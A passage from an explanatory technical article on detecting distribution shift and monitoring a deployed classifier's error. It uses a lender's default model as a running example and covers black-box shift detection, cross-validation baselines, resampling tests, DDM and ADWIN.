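where μ₁ and μ₂ are the two means and σ² is the variance of each feature. For a shift of one standard deviation, this gives 0.031 with 10 features and 0.0036 with 100. The general bound on the error in estimating MMD² doesn't shrink with the number of features, so the true value becomes harder to tell from zero.

The median rule gave the highest power in this example. But for Laplace distributions with a Laplace kernel, it made MMD² shrink exponentially, and much larger bandwidths worked better. The researchers consider their calculations and simulations a first step and leave a general proof to later work.

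One remedy is to reduce the data to fewer dimensions before testing. Principal component analysis replaces the features with a few weighted sums that keep as much of the variation as possible. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each case into a short list of numbers. Either method can leave fewer irrelevant features in the test, but it can also remove the shift. For example, a rare warning flag on a loan application varies so little that principal component analysis could drop it, along with any change in how often it occurs.

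### Black-box shift detection

A classifier's output is also a compressed version of its input. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) proposes running a trained classifier on old and new data and applying a two-sample test to the two sets of outputs. This distribution test, called black-box shift detection, can't be used until a classifier has been trained.

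In one example, a clinic trains a pneumonia classifier in August on X-rays from patients, 0.1% of whom had the disease. In January, the classifier flags 5% of patients. The classifier is the same, so the X-rays must have changed, but the true rate of pneumonia may not be 5%.

Working out the true rate requires the label-shift assumption, which is that patients with pneumonia look the same as before and so do patients without it. The lender can make the same assumption about defaulters and repayers. Its one-fact rule predicts default for 60% of defaulters and 10% of repayers. If a share π of new applicants will default, then

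share predicted to default = 0.6π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.1 + 0.5π

π was 20% among the old loans, so the rule predicted default for 20% of them. In the recession it predicts default for 30%, which gives π = 40%, the true rate. The lender can calculate this months before the outcomes arrive.

The calculation works only if the classifier's confusion matrix is invertible. This matrix records how often each prediction occurs with each true class, and it is invertible when different mixes of true classes always produce different mixes of predictions. A classifier that predicts repayment for everyone is correct on 80% of the old loans, but it fails this condition because its predictions would be the same even if every new borrower defaulted.

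The condition can also fail when one class is so rare that the classifier never predicts it. In that case, Lipton and colleagues suggest using predicted probabilities instead of predicted classes, or merging the rare class with another. They also assume that every class in the new data occurs in the old data. Under these assumptions, they prove that the distribution of predictions stays the same if and only if the class frequencies have not changed.

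A test on a classifier's outputs is more powerful when the classifier is better. Lipton and colleagues removed some of the fives from their reference images of handwritten digits and ran a KS test on a neural network's outputs. With half of the fives missing, the KS test had more power than a kernel test on the images themselves, and training the network for longer increased its power. On tabular data, Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt found that the method became less sensitive as the classifier's predictive power dropped.

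If the label-shift assumption is false, an alarm still means the inputs have changed, but the estimated class frequencies can be badly wrong. Under the new broker, the formula would again give a default rate of 40%, although the true rate is 25%.

Lipton and colleagues propose that the lender check the assumption by weighting its old loans by the estimated change in each class, then comparing their features with those of the new applications. If the only feature is the record of missed payments, the check is useless, because weights of 2 for defaulters and 0.75 for repayers reproduce the new share of 30% exactly. With twenty features, a mismatch in the other features could show that the assumption is wrong.

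### How the tests performed on images

*Failing Loudly*, by Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, compared these methods on two collections of small images, MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. The researchers kept a held-out reference sample unchanged and altered the new images by adding noise, by rotating, moving or enlarging them, or by making small changes designed to fool a classifier. In other cases they removed images of one class. They varied the strength of the alterations, applied them to 10%, 50% or 100% of the images concerned, and repeated each experiment on five random splits of the data. All tests used the 5% significance level.

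The share of simulated shifts that each method detected depended heavily on the number of new images.

| Method | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on the classifier's predicted probabilities | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| KS tests on the raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Chi-square test on the predicted classes | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Domain classifier | 21% | 51% | 67% |
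| MMD on the raw pixels | 28% | 55% | not run |
| MMD after compression by an untrained autoencoder | 43% | 61% | not run |

Compression helped both the KS tests and MMD. Black-box detection did best overall, but only when it used predicted probabilities, because reducing each output to a single predicted class loses much of the signal. The domain classifier did badly with few images, since it has to use half of them for training.

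These averages hide large differences between shifts. When the new sample contained only zeros and some of the images were also rotated, moved or enlarged, the best method detected the shift every time with 20 images. When the researchers only removed some of the zeros, it detected the shift 7% of the time with 100 images and 70% of the time with 10,000. Removing zeros causes label shift, which black-box detection was designed for. But some of these shifts were tiny, since removing a tenth of the zeros lowers their share from about 10% to 9%.

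*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) later reproduced the noise experiment and found that the amount of data needed depends heavily on the fraction of cases affected. To reach a median p-value below 0.05, separate KS tests on each dimension needed 50 cases when every case had noise, 200 when half did, and 10,000 when a tenth did. Projecting the data onto 32 dimensions made the KS tests less powerful, and they needed 10,000 cases even when every case had noise. Reducing dimensions therefore doesn't always increase power, and the lender should try it on simulated shifts of the kind it fears.

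Medical images gave a different ranking. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, used 130,486 images of the retina from 31,805 patients. They trained a network to grade diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, then simulated changes in the patients and in image quality. They compared three tests:

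- a domain classifier
- an MMD test whose kernel is a trained neural network
- KS tests on the grading network's outputs, which is black-box detection

The domain classifier did best. With 500 training images from each distribution and another 500 for the test, it always detected a change to patients with other eye diseases or to images of only adequate quality. With 1,000 training images, it detected the change in quality 14% of the time with 10 test images, 81% with 100 and 100% with 500. The kernel test detected that change only 42% of the time with 500 test images.

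A change to female patients only was much harder to detect. Women made up about 60% of the original patients, so this was a large change in the population, but human experts cannot tell a patient's sex from a retinal image. The domain classifier needed 30,000 training images to detect the change 79% of the time. With 1,000, its detection rate was no higher than its false alarm rate, which stayed near 5%. The other two tests failed to detect the change.

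Koch and colleagues point out that black-box detection can pick up only changes that affect the grading network's outputs. The change to patients with other eye diseases probably affected them, and all three tests detected it about equally well. A domain classifier can learn any difference between the images if it has enough of them and a suitable design. With 500 test images, its detection rate for the change in image quality fell from 100% to 18% when the researchers replaced its 50-layer network with one of four convolutional layers.

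The two studies are compatible. Black-box detection is the better choice when new cases are few, because it needs none of them for training. A domain classifier needs more data, but it is worth using when the lender also wants to know about changes that its default model ignores. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt ran KS tests on both the features and the model's outputs for their 21 tabular datasets, with a threshold calibrated on the reference data. The combined tests were more accurate overall than either set alone.

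### How long it takes to fill a window

A monitoring system usually collects new cases into windows and tests each window when it is full. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz trained networks on one collection of aerial photographs and deployed them on two others. The smallest network's accuracy fell from 98% to 84% on one of the new collections. They then ran eight detectors from two free software libraries, Alibi-Detect and NannyML, on windows of 16, 32 and 64 images.

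Larger windows helped some detectors more than others. On the collection where accuracy fell to 84%, Alibi-Detect's Cramér-von Mises test had a high detection rate even with 16 images. This test is related to the KS test, but it adds up the gaps between two distributions instead of taking the widest. NannyML's Hellinger distance did poorly with small windows and improved as they grew. These rates cover only shifted windows, so they don't show how often each detector would raise false alarms.

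The total delay is the time to fill the window plus the time to run the test. Almansour and Tonguz measured only the running time, because the filling time depends on the application. A drone that takes one photograph per second fills a window of 16 in 16 seconds and a window of 64 in about a minute. A lender that receives 50 applications a day needs ten days to fill a window of 500, so the running time hardly matters.

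The researchers also tried methods that judge each image separately, which avoids the wait. Most took less than a millisecond per image, but they separated the two collections poorly. When set to catch 95% of their target cases, they raised false alarms on 83% to 88% of the others.

### Seasons, repeat customers and bad reference samples

Seasonal patterns cause alarms that are statistically correct but useless, as with the weekly pattern in the Belgian card payments. *Context-Aware Drift Detection* (2022) notes that a common response is to make the detector less sensitive, which also makes it worse at detecting real problems. A better remedy is to compare data from the same point in the cycle, such as December with earlier Decembers.

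Matching is harder when the new window contains a mixture of conditions, such as an unusual number of weekend applications. *Context-Aware Drift Detection* therefore lets the user specify which context may vary, and tests only for differences that the context cannot explain. In the simplest case, the lender could weight its old applications so that the share submitted on weekends matches the share in the new ones.

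Dependent observations cause false alarms. Suppose each sample of 500 applications comes from 100 customers who each applied five times with the same income. Each sample then has only 100 independent incomes, so the critical value should be 0.19. A lender that uses 0.086 will get a false alarm about four times in five. To avoid this, it can keep one application per customer or, in a permutation test, move all of a customer's applications together.

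Time series may have no such groups to keep together. *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests* (2014) explains that shuffling a time series destroys the similarity between neighbouring points, so the shuffled data vary less than the real data and the test gives too many false alarms. Its alternative, the wild bootstrap, keeps the points in order and multiplies their contributions to the test statistic by random weights. Neighbouring points get similar weights, which preserves the dependence.

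*A Kernel Test for Three-Variable Interactions with Random Processes* (2016) compared the two methods on simulated series of 1,000 points. As the dependence grew stronger, the permutation test's false alarm rate rose far above the 5% limit, while the wild bootstrap's stayed within it. The experiment tested for interactions among three variables rather than differences between two samples, but shuffling breaks the dependence in both cases. *Kernel Two-Sample and Independence Tests for Non-Stationary Random Processes* (2020) lists the wild bootstrap among methods that require a stationary series, one whose statistical pattern doesn't change over time, and adds that it treats points as independent once they are far enough apart. A lender whose data vary strongly by season therefore has to account for the seasonal pattern before using it.

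A badly chosen reference sample can cause a false alarm on the first day. In black-box detection, the lender shouldn't use the classifier's training loans as the reference sample, because a classifier is usually more confident about cases it was trained on. *Failing Loudly* compared new images with held-out ones for every method.

Even a standard split of a dataset can be a poor reference. Rabanser and colleagues found a shift (p = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰) between the official training and test images of MNIST, which researchers generally treat as coming from the same distribution. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, while those in the test set are more open and centred. This difference did no apparent harm to the classifier. Before relying on a reference sample, the lender can test it against other data from the same normal period. If the test detects a shift, the lender collected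 the two samples differently and should pool them and split them again at random.

Reference samples also go out of date, but replacing them every month can hide a slow change. Suppose the share of applicants with a missed payment rises by half a percentage point a month, from 20% to 30% over twenty months. Comparing one month's 500 applications with the previous month's 500 will almost never detect the change. The lender can compare each month with both the previous month and a fixed reference sample from the period when it validated the classifier. When it retrains the classifier on newer loans, it should replace the fixed sample too.

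## How is a trained model's error compared with its cross-validation error?

Comparing applications can show that a lender's applicants have changed, but not that its classifier makes more mistakes. Once borrowers have repaid or defaulted on some of the new loans, the lender can count the mistakes. *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* reports that most studies detect a shift by noticing a drop in a classifier's performance. A formal test adds a rule for deciding when a drop is too large to be due to chance.

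### Testing one batch of loans

Suppose the lender has trained a classifier on all twenty features, and its cross-validation error is 10%. The comparison has four steps:

1. The lender estimates the expected error e₀ by cross-validation on its old loans.
2. Before looking at any new outcomes, it fixes a tolerance (the largest rise in error it is willing to ignore) and a false alarm rate.
3. It collects n new loans with known outcomes and calculates e, the share that the classifier misjudged.
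4. It tests whether e exceeds e₀ plus the tolerance by more than chance would explain.

Suppose the tolerance is zero and the classifier misjudges 54 of 400 new loans, or 13.5%. If its true error were still 10%, the lender would expect 40 mistakes, and the standard error of e would be √(0.1 × 0.9/400), or 1.5 percentage points. The observed error is 3.5 points above the forecast, so z, the difference divided by its standard error, is about 2.3. A z this high would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. The lender cares only about a rise in error, so it uses a one-sided test, which signals at the 5% level when z exceeds 1.645.

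This calculation treats the 10% as exact, but the lender had to estimate it. If the estimate came from m = 1,000 loans, the formula becomes

z = (e − e₀) / √(e₀(1 − e₀)(1/n + 1/m))

and z falls to about 2.0. The test still signals a rise, but the evidence is weaker.

If the lender tolerates a rise of two percentage points, it must compare 13.5% with 12%, and z is only about 0.9 even if the baseline is exact. The 54 mistakes are fairly good evidence that the error has risen, but not that it has risen by more than two points. A 95% confidence interval for the new error runs from about 10% to 17%.

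The number of labelled loans needed depends mainly on the size of the rise. To have 80% power to detect a rise from e₀ to e₁ with a one-sided test at the 5% level, the lender needs about

n = [(1.645 × √(e₀(1 − e₀)) + 0.84 × √(e₁(1 − e₁))) / (e₁ − e₀)]²

new loans if the baseline is exact. An uncertain baseline raises the number.

| Rise in error | New loans needed if the 10% is exact | New loans needed if the 10% came from 1,000 loans |
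|---|---|---|
| From 10% to 20% | 70 | 75 |
| From 10% to 15% | 250 | 325 |
| From 10% to 12% | 1,470 | No number is enough |

In the last row, the baseline's standard error is almost one point, about half the rise that the lender wants to detect. Even with unlimited new loans, the power would not exceed about 68% unless the lender first made its baseline more precise. A tolerance also requires more labels, since showing that an error of 15% exceeds 12% takes about 775 new loans.

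The 5% false alarm rate applies to one test of one batch, so a lender that repeats the test every month will get more false alarms. The batch also has to represent the new loans as a whole, which it won't if early defaults are added before the outcomes of the other loans are known.

### What cross-validation estimates

The lender wants to know the error of the classifier it is using, but cross-validation comes closer to estimating the average error of classifiers that the same training method would produce from other samples of the same size. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved this for linear regression fitted by ordinary least squares, with normally distributed noise of constant variance. In this setting, the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of the fitted model's true error when the inputs are held fixed.

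The true error depends on the fitted coefficients, while the cross-validation estimate depends only on the residuals, the differences between the outcomes and the fitted values. In this model the coefficients and the residuals are independent. So if a second lender had identical applicants but a fresh set of outcomes, the first lender could learn as much about its own model from the second lender's cross-validation estimate as from its own.

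Bates and colleagues studied classification in simulations but did not prove a result for it. With logistic regression, the correlation between the cross-validation estimate and the fitted classifier's true error was small, though larger than with linear regression. The estimate was slightly closer to the average error than to the fitted classifier's error.

The distinction between the average error and the particular classifier's error probably matters little to a lender with 1,000 loans and twenty features. When the number of features stays fixed and the sample grows, the gap between the two shrinks faster than the uncertainty of the estimate. The distinction matters more with few cases and many features, such as 90 patients and 1,000 gene measurements.

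### Why the baseline is less certain than it looks

The formula for z treats the 1,000 cross-validated loans as independent tests. They aren't, because each loan is used to test one classifier and to train the others. Any two classifiers in five-fold cross-validation share most of their training data, and their errors tend to rise and fall together. The average error therefore varies more from sample to sample than the formula implies.

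Bates and colleagues give an example of logistic regression with 90 cases and 1,000 features. The usual 90% confidence intervals missed the true error 31% of the time instead of 10%. The usual estimate of the variance was too small by a factor of about 2.65, so the intervals should have been about 1.6 times as wide. If the lender's baseline had the same fault, its z would drop from 2.0 to 1.6, just below the threshold for signalling a rise.

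The example is extreme. In a linear model with twenty features, the usual intervals were poor until the sample reached about 400 cases. A lender should be fairly safe using the usual standard error with 1,000 loans, but should not trust it with 100.

Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 that one run of cross-validation allows no unbiased estimate of its own variance. To estimate how far off cross-validation is likely to be, Bates and colleagues therefore set aside one fold, cross-validate on the rest, and compare the resulting error estimate with the actual error on the fold they set aside. The squared difference includes both the error of the estimate and the noise from testing on a small fold. They estimate the noise separately, subtract it, and average the result over many random splits. With 200 cases and 1,000 features, intervals based on this method missed the true error 8% of the time,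 compared with 21% for the usual intervals.

In their experiments, the method required about 1,000 times as many model fits as ordinary cross-validation, but this still took only about ten seconds for the logistic regression with 90 cases. *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression* (2026) notes that Bates and colleagues also suggest repeating the entire procedure several times and averaging the results. *Confidence intervals for the Cox model test error from cross-validation* (2022) applies the method to Cox models, which predict the time until an event such as default, because the usual intervals are too narrow for these models too.

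### When the expected error is too low

An uncertain baseline weakens the test, and one that is too low also causes false alarms. Tuning is the most common reason for a low baseline. Most classifiers have settings, such as the depth of a decision tree, and the lender might cross-validate twenty settings and keep the one with the lowest error. That error is too low as a forecast, because the chosen setting probably did well on those folds partly by chance.

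Suppose all twenty settings have a true error of 10%, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.95 percentage points. If the estimates were independent, the lowest estimate would average about 8.2%. The estimates are correlated because they come from the same loans, but even with a correlation of 0.8, the lowest would average about 9.2%.

A lender that treats 9.2% as exact will get a false alarm about 15% of the time with 400 new loans, instead of 5%. With 4,000 new loans, the false alarm rate rises above 50%, because a larger batch makes it easier to detect the gap between the faulty baseline and the true error.

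The remedy is to tune without the loans used to measure the error. The lender sets aside one fold, chooses the settings by cross-validation within the other folds, trains a classifier with those settings, and tests it on the fold it set aside. It then repeats this for every other fold. Any other step that uses the outcomes, such as picking the most predictive features, must also exclude the fold that was set aside. People usually call this procedure "nested cross-validation". Bates and colleagues use the same name for their method of calculating confidence intervals, but that method doesn't by itself correct for tuning.

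Repeat customers can also make the baseline too low. Suppose 40% of the old loans went to people who had another loan in the training folds. The classifier has partly learned to identify these people, so it misclassifies only 7% of their loans, compared with 12% of loans to other customers. Cross-validation with random folds then gives an expected error of 10%. If every new loan goes to a new customer, the error will be 12% even though the relation between applications and defaults hasn't changed.

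Grouped splits, which keep all of a customer's loans in the same fold, would have given a forecast of about 12%. But if 40% of the new loans also go to customers in the training data, 10% is the better forecast, because the folds should match the conditions in which the lender will use the classifier.

Random folds are also unrealistic when the data are ordered in time, because they can train a classifier on loans made in June and test it on loans made in May. A time-ordered split trains the classifier on loans up to some date, tests it on later ones, then moves the date forward and repeats. The lender should leave a gap between the training and test periods as long as outcomes take to arrive, since in real use it can't train on loans whose outcomes it doesn't know yet.

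When cross-validation uses time-ordered splits, the expected error already includes the usual deterioration between training and use, so an alarm suggests that the classifier is getting worse faster than it used to. With random splits, an alarm may only reflect a slow drift that was already under way in the old data.

The simplest safeguard is a test set of old loans that the lender sets aside before any training or tuning and uses only once, to measure the final classifier's error. If the lender doesn't retrain the classifier afterwards, the result estimates the error of the classifier in use, and the usual standard error is valid. However, the estimate is less precise than one from cross-validation. When Bates and colleagues held out a fifth of their data, the intervals were about twice as wide. Very small test sets also give unreliable intervals. With ten of 50 cases from a crop-mapping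 dataset held out, the nominal 90% intervals missed the true error 35% of the time.

An untouched test set also helps to explain an alarm. Suppose the cross-validation error was 10% and the model's error on new loans is 13.5%. If its error on the untouched old loans is also about 13.5%, the 10% baseline was probably too low, and the lender has no evidence of a shift.

### Correcting the baseline for a known change in applicants

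Sometimes the lender already knows that its applicants have changed and wants to find out whether anything else has. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, correct the expected error for a covariate shift. They run cross-validation as usual, but multiply each held-out case's error by the weight w(x) = P_new(x)/P_old(x):

weighted expected error = (1/m) × sum of w(xᵢ) × errorᵢ, over all m old loans

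Here errorᵢ is 1 if the classifier misjudges loan i and 0 if it doesn't.

For example, the rule that uses only missed payments misjudged 80 of the old borrowers with a missed payment and 80 without one. With the new broker's weights of 1.5 and 0.875, the weighted number of mistakes in 1,000 loans is 80 × 1.5 + 80 × 0.875 = 190, so the expected error is 19%, which is exactly the rule's error under the new broker. A lender that used the uncorrected 16% would get an alarm about a change it already knew of.

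The correction can also show that the change in applicants isn't the whole explanation. The recession leads to the same weights, so the forecast is again 19%, but the rule's actual error is 22%. The extra three points come from the changed relation between applications and defaults. Even if the 19% forecast is exact, the lender needs about 1,100 new loans to detect the difference with 80% power.

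Sugiyama and colleagues mention a variant for label shift that weights each case by the change in the frequency of its class. In the recession, each defaulter counts twice and each repayer 0.75 times. The 80 defaulters the rule missed then count as 160 mistakes, and the 80 repayers it misjudged count as 60, which gives the correct error of 22%.

When cross-validation holds out one case at a time, the weighted estimate is a provably unbiased estimate of the error of a classifier trained on one case fewer. This holds for any type of classifier and any measure of error, provided that P(Y|X) stays the same and the weights are finite and known.

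In their experiments, Sugiyama and colleagues used weighted cross-validation to choose a setting for a classifier rather than to detect a shift. On simulated data in which the input distribution shifted, its error estimates were close to the true error, while those from ordinary cross-validation were far off. Choosing the setting by weighted cross-validation gave an average test error of 10.8%, compared with 13.2% for ordinary cross-validation and 9.0% for the best possible choice.

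The gains on real data were much smaller. The task was to tell which of two movements a person intended from recordings of electrical brain activity, using 14 datasets from five people. Weighted cross-validation did better than ordinary cross-validation on three datasets, by 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points, and equally well on the other eleven. Each dataset had about 112 test cases, so these small differences are weak evidence of a practical benefit.

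The correction fails when some weights are extreme. Suppose only 10 of the lender's 1,000 old borrowers were self-employed, but 30% of new applicants are. Each of those ten loans gets a weight of 30, so one extra mistake among them raises the expected error by three percentage points. The effective sample size, (sum of the weights)²/(sum of the squared weights), is a common measure of how much information is left after weighting. It is about 105 here, compared with about 940 for the new broker. If the old data had no self-employed borrowers at all, the lender would have no basis for a forecast.

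Sugiyama and colleagues face a similar problem when they train with the weights, because full weights can make the fitted classifier unstable. They reduce the instability by raising each weight to a power between 0 and 1. Doing the same to the weights in the baseline would make it more stable too, but would move the forecast back towards the uncorrected error.

In practice the lender also has to estimate the weights. According to Sugiyama et al. (2007), in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection*, dividing one estimated density by another tends to work poorly with many features, so they estimate the ratio directly. The lender can also estimate the ratio directly from a domain classifier's probabilities.

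### Deliberately biased test sets

Cieslak and Chawla (2007), in *Detecting Fractures in Classifier Performance*, tested how known changes affect classifiers' accuracy. They ran four types of classifier on nine datasets, including satellite images, company finances and mammograms. They trained on half of each dataset, validated on 20% and tested on 30%, so their baseline was error on a held-out validation set rather than cross-validation error.

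They then removed a quarter or a half of the test cases in one of three ways. The first was to remove cases at random, which left the distribution unchanged. The second was to remove the cases with the highest values of one feature. The third was to remove those same cases and also hide that feature from the classifier. They repeated this for every feature.

They drew 100 bootstrap samples (random samples with replacement) from each set of predictions, calculated each sample's accuracy, and compared validation and test accuracy with the Friedman test, which uses ranks. The p-values fell as the bias grew. Decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers were less sensitive than naive Bayes classifiers and support vector machines. With half of the cases removed and the feature hidden, the p-value was below 0.15 for every classifier on every dataset.

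These p-values overstate the evidence because the bootstrap samples reuse the same predictions. Drawing more samples makes a chance difference look more significant without adding data. The largest effects also came from the version with a hidden feature, where the classifier lost an input and also faced a different mix of cases. The experiment supports the broad point that validation error can become a poor predictor of test error when the test cases change, but it doesn't support a particular threshold for an alarm.

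Cieslak and Chawla recommend a detector that needs no labels for the new cases. It applies the Kruskal-Wallis test, another rank test, to the classifier's predicted probabilities on the validation and test sets. They suggest it as a first check because its p-values closely followed those from the accuracy comparison. If it detects a change, they look for the cause with a KS test on each feature.

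The KS tests were good at detecting that something had changed but poor at identifying which features had changed. On the satellite images, removing the cases with the highest values of one feature made at least 87% of the 36 features fail the test, because the features are correlated. The finance data came from two separate two-year periods, and 40% of its features failed before the researchers removed anything.

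Cieslak and Chawla therefore add the Hellinger distance, which compares the shares of cases in each bin of a feature and runs from 0 for identical distributions to √2 for ones that don't overlap. They argue that it isolates the biased features better, but their evidence is doubtful. They found that the distances were usually negatively skewed and took this to mean that a few features had very large distances, but a few very large distances would produce a positive skew.

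Their most useful suggestion for a lender may be to create such biases before launch. The lender could remove the high earners from a validation set, then the applicants with large debts, and measure how much each classifier's error rises. A classifier with a slightly higher expected error might be the better choice if its error changes less.

### Comparing the newest data with reshuffled data

Harel, Crammer and colleagues (2014), in *Concept Drift Detection Through Resampling*, avoid the need for a separate formula for the baseline's uncertainty. They compare a classifier's error on the newest data with its error when old and new data are mixed at random. For a lender with 1,000 old loans and 400 new ones, the method works as follows:

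1. The lender trains a classifier on the 1,000 old loans and measures its error on the 400 new ones.
2. It pools all 1,400 loans and splits them at random into 1,000 for training and 400 for testing.
3. It trains a fresh classifier on the random training set and measures its error on the random test set.
4. It repeats the random split P times.
5. The p-value is (1 + the number of random splits whose error is at least the error from step 1 minus the tolerance)/(P + 1).

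Suppose the error on the new loans is 13.5%, and 14 of 500 random splits give an error at least as high. The p-value with no tolerance is 15/501, or 0.03. With a tolerance of two percentage points, the lender counts every split with an error of 11.5% or more. If 176 splits meet that threshold, the p-value is 0.35 and the test raises no alarm.

The random splits work like repeated cross-validation on the pooled loans. Every error in the comparison comes from a classifier trained on 1,000 loans and tested on 400 others, and the spread of errors across the random splits shows how much the error varies by chance. If the test finds no change, the new loans are added to the training data and the next batch becomes the test window.

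Harel and colleagues monitor error so that harmless changes don't trigger retraining. A lender that discards its old loans after a harmless change may end up with a worse classifier because it has less data to learn from. The method also works with measures of error other than the share of mistakes. For example, the lender could count a missed default as five times as costly as a rejected good borrower.

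The test of the method used 18,846 messages from internet newsgroups, grouped into six subjects. The task was to predict whether a simulated user would like a message. After every 1,000 messages, the user's opinion of two randomly chosen subjects flipped. Each run had ten such changes, and a detection counted if it came within 100 messages of the change.

| Method | Share of changes detected | Share of alarms that were correct | Classifier's error |
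|---|---|---|---|
| Reshuffling | 95% | 92% | 19% |
| DDM, which tracks the running error | 67% | 24% | 21% |
| STEPD, which compares recent accuracy with earlier accuracy | 51% | 51% | 21% |
| Always training on the last 500 messages | – | – | 20% |
| Never discarding old messages | – | – | 38% |

Reshuffling detected the changes much better than the other detectors, but it gave the classifier an error only one point lower than simply retraining on the last 500 messages. The researchers also simulated the changes and made each one abrupt, which suits a method that compares two windows.

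One version of the method adds a warning level for gradual changes. If a new batch looks suspicious but doesn't justify an alarm, the method keeps it out of the training data and tests the next batch against the same earlier data. Without this step, each slightly changed batch would join the training data and make the next one look more normal. In tests that mixed in the user's new opinions over 400 messages, this version missed the change in 5 of 100 runs, compared with 14 for the basic version and 42 for DDM.

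As with distribution tests, a larger window makes the test more accurate but takes longer to fill. The method also takes a lot of computation, since 500 random splits require training 500 extra classifiers for each test, although they can be trained in parallel. Harel and colleagues prove guarantees only for stable training methods, whose results change little when a single case changes, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers and regularised support vector machines.

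The test also assumes that cases are independent over time. If they aren't, Harel and colleagues suggest shuffling whole blocks of neighbouring cases and dropping the first part of each block. A lender with repeat customers should keep each customer's loans together here too.

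## How can error be monitored continuously without constant false alarms?

If the lender tests each week's new outcomes separately at the 5% level, then over a year in which nothing changes, it has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95⁵²) and will get 2.6 false alarms on average.

A Bonferroni correction would bring the yearly chance of a false alarm back to 5%, but z would then have to exceed 3.1 each week instead of 1.645. Detecting a rise in error from 10% to 15% with 80% power would take about 605 loans a week instead of 250. Monitoring also has no set end date, so the lender doesn't know how many tests to correct for. It can spread a total of 5% over an endless series by limiting the chance of a false alarm on test i to 0.05/2ⁱ or, more evenly, 0.05 × 6/(π²i²). The second formula still leaves only 0.001% for the test in week 52.

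Adding each week's loans to a growing total and retesting the total doesn't solve the problem either. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated streams of 1,000 zeros and ones with a constant mean of 0.6. As the data arrived, they kept recalculating an ordinary lower bound on the mean that should be wrong 10% of the time. At any single sample size, the bound was wrong in 10% of streams, but the share of streams in which it had been wrong at least once soon rose well above 10%.

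### The Drift Detection Method

The Drift Detection Method (DDM) dates from 2004. Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, designed it for classifiers that keep learning as outcomes arrive. After case i, DDM calculates the share of mistakes so far, pᵢ, and its standard deviation:

sᵢ = √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/i)

As long as the data follow the same pattern, more training should lower the error. DDM therefore records the values of p and s at the moment when their sum was lowest, and calls them p_min and s_min. It has two alarm levels:

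warning: pᵢ + sᵢ ≥ p_min + 2 × s_min

drift: pᵢ + sᵢ ≥ p_min + 3 × s_min

Suppose the lender's classifier has been wrong on 10% of 1,000 loans, so s is 0.95 percentage points. The warning level is 11.9% and the drift level is 12.8%. If the error now jumps to 20%, p + s will typically reach the warning level after about 105 more loans and the drift level after about 240. DDM then trains a new classifier on the cases since the warning, only about 135 loans here. If the error falls back before p + s reaches the drift level, DDM treats the warning as a false alarm and keeps the old classifier.

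DDM's warning and drift levels are less strict than the 95% and 99% confidence that Gama and colleagues attribute to them. Since s appears on both sides of the rule, p needs to rise by only about one standard deviation to reach the warning level and two to reach the drift level. DDM also makes a new comparison after every case, always against the classifier's best result so far, which may be due to luck. Suppose the lender starts recording after 30 loans. A classifier with a true error of 10% has a 4% chance of making no mistakes on those loans, in which case p_min and s_min are both zero and the next mistake triggers a drift alarm. The rule doesn't limit the chance of a false alarm over the classifier's lifetime, although Gama and colleagues report that DDM raised none on census data they assumed to be stable.

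DDM also becomes slower after a long period of stable error, because p averages over more old cases. After 10,000 loans at a 10% error rate, DDM would need about 640 loans to reach the drift level following the same jump to 20%, instead of 240. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* describes a variant, RDDM, that reduces this problem by periodically removing old cases. Another variant, EDDM, tracks the number of cases between consecutive mistakes instead of the error rate, and the survey reports that it detects gradual changes better.

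### ADWIN

ADWIN avoids a long memory by changing how much of the past it uses. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, keep a window of recent results whose length depends on the data, so the user doesn't have to guess how quickly changes will occur. After each new result, ADWIN considers every way of splitting the window into an older part with n₀ cases and a newer part with n₁. It compares the difference between their average errors with

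ε_cut = √(ln(4n/δ)/(2m)), where n = n₀ + n₁ and m = n₀n₁/n

δ is the false alarm rate that the user accepts. If the difference exceeds ε_cut for any split, ADWIN signals a change and drops the oldest cases until the difference no longer exceeds ε_cut for any split. The window grows while the error is stable and shrinks after a change.

With δ at 5% and 1,000 old loans at a 10% error rate, ADWIN typically cuts its window about 1,600 loans after the error rate jumps to 20%. With 10,000 old loans, it takes about 730. A long stable period helps ADWIN because it gives a more precise estimate of the old error rate, but it slows DDM down. Common implementations of ADWIN need fewer cases than this because they use a tighter bound that accounts for the variance of the errors.

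If the true error is constant throughout the window, the chance that ADWIN cuts the window at any given step is at most δ. If the true errors of the two parts differ by more than 2ε_cut, ADWIN drops the older part with probability at least 1 − δ. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* gives 2ε_cut as the threshold for a cut, but the original method uses ε_cut.

ADWIN checks for change at every step, but its limit on false alarms applies only to a single step. *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021), a study of repeated choices between options whose payoffs change, shows that when a run's length T is known in advance, ADWIN makes no false cuts during the entire run with probability at least 1 − 2/T. Over 10,000 steps, the chance of a false cut is at most 0.02%. This guarantee requires a much wider margin for error, which allows the average of 1,000 cases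 to lie up to 11.8 percentage points from its true value. The detector will therefore miss many changes that a lender would care about.

### Sequential risk monitoring

Podkopaev and Ramdas limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, without an end date. They compare new errors with a fixed baseline, and the lender chooses how large a rise to tolerate. The method has three steps:

1. The lender measures the classifier's error R̂ on n old loans that it held out from training, and calculates an upper bound U on the normal error.
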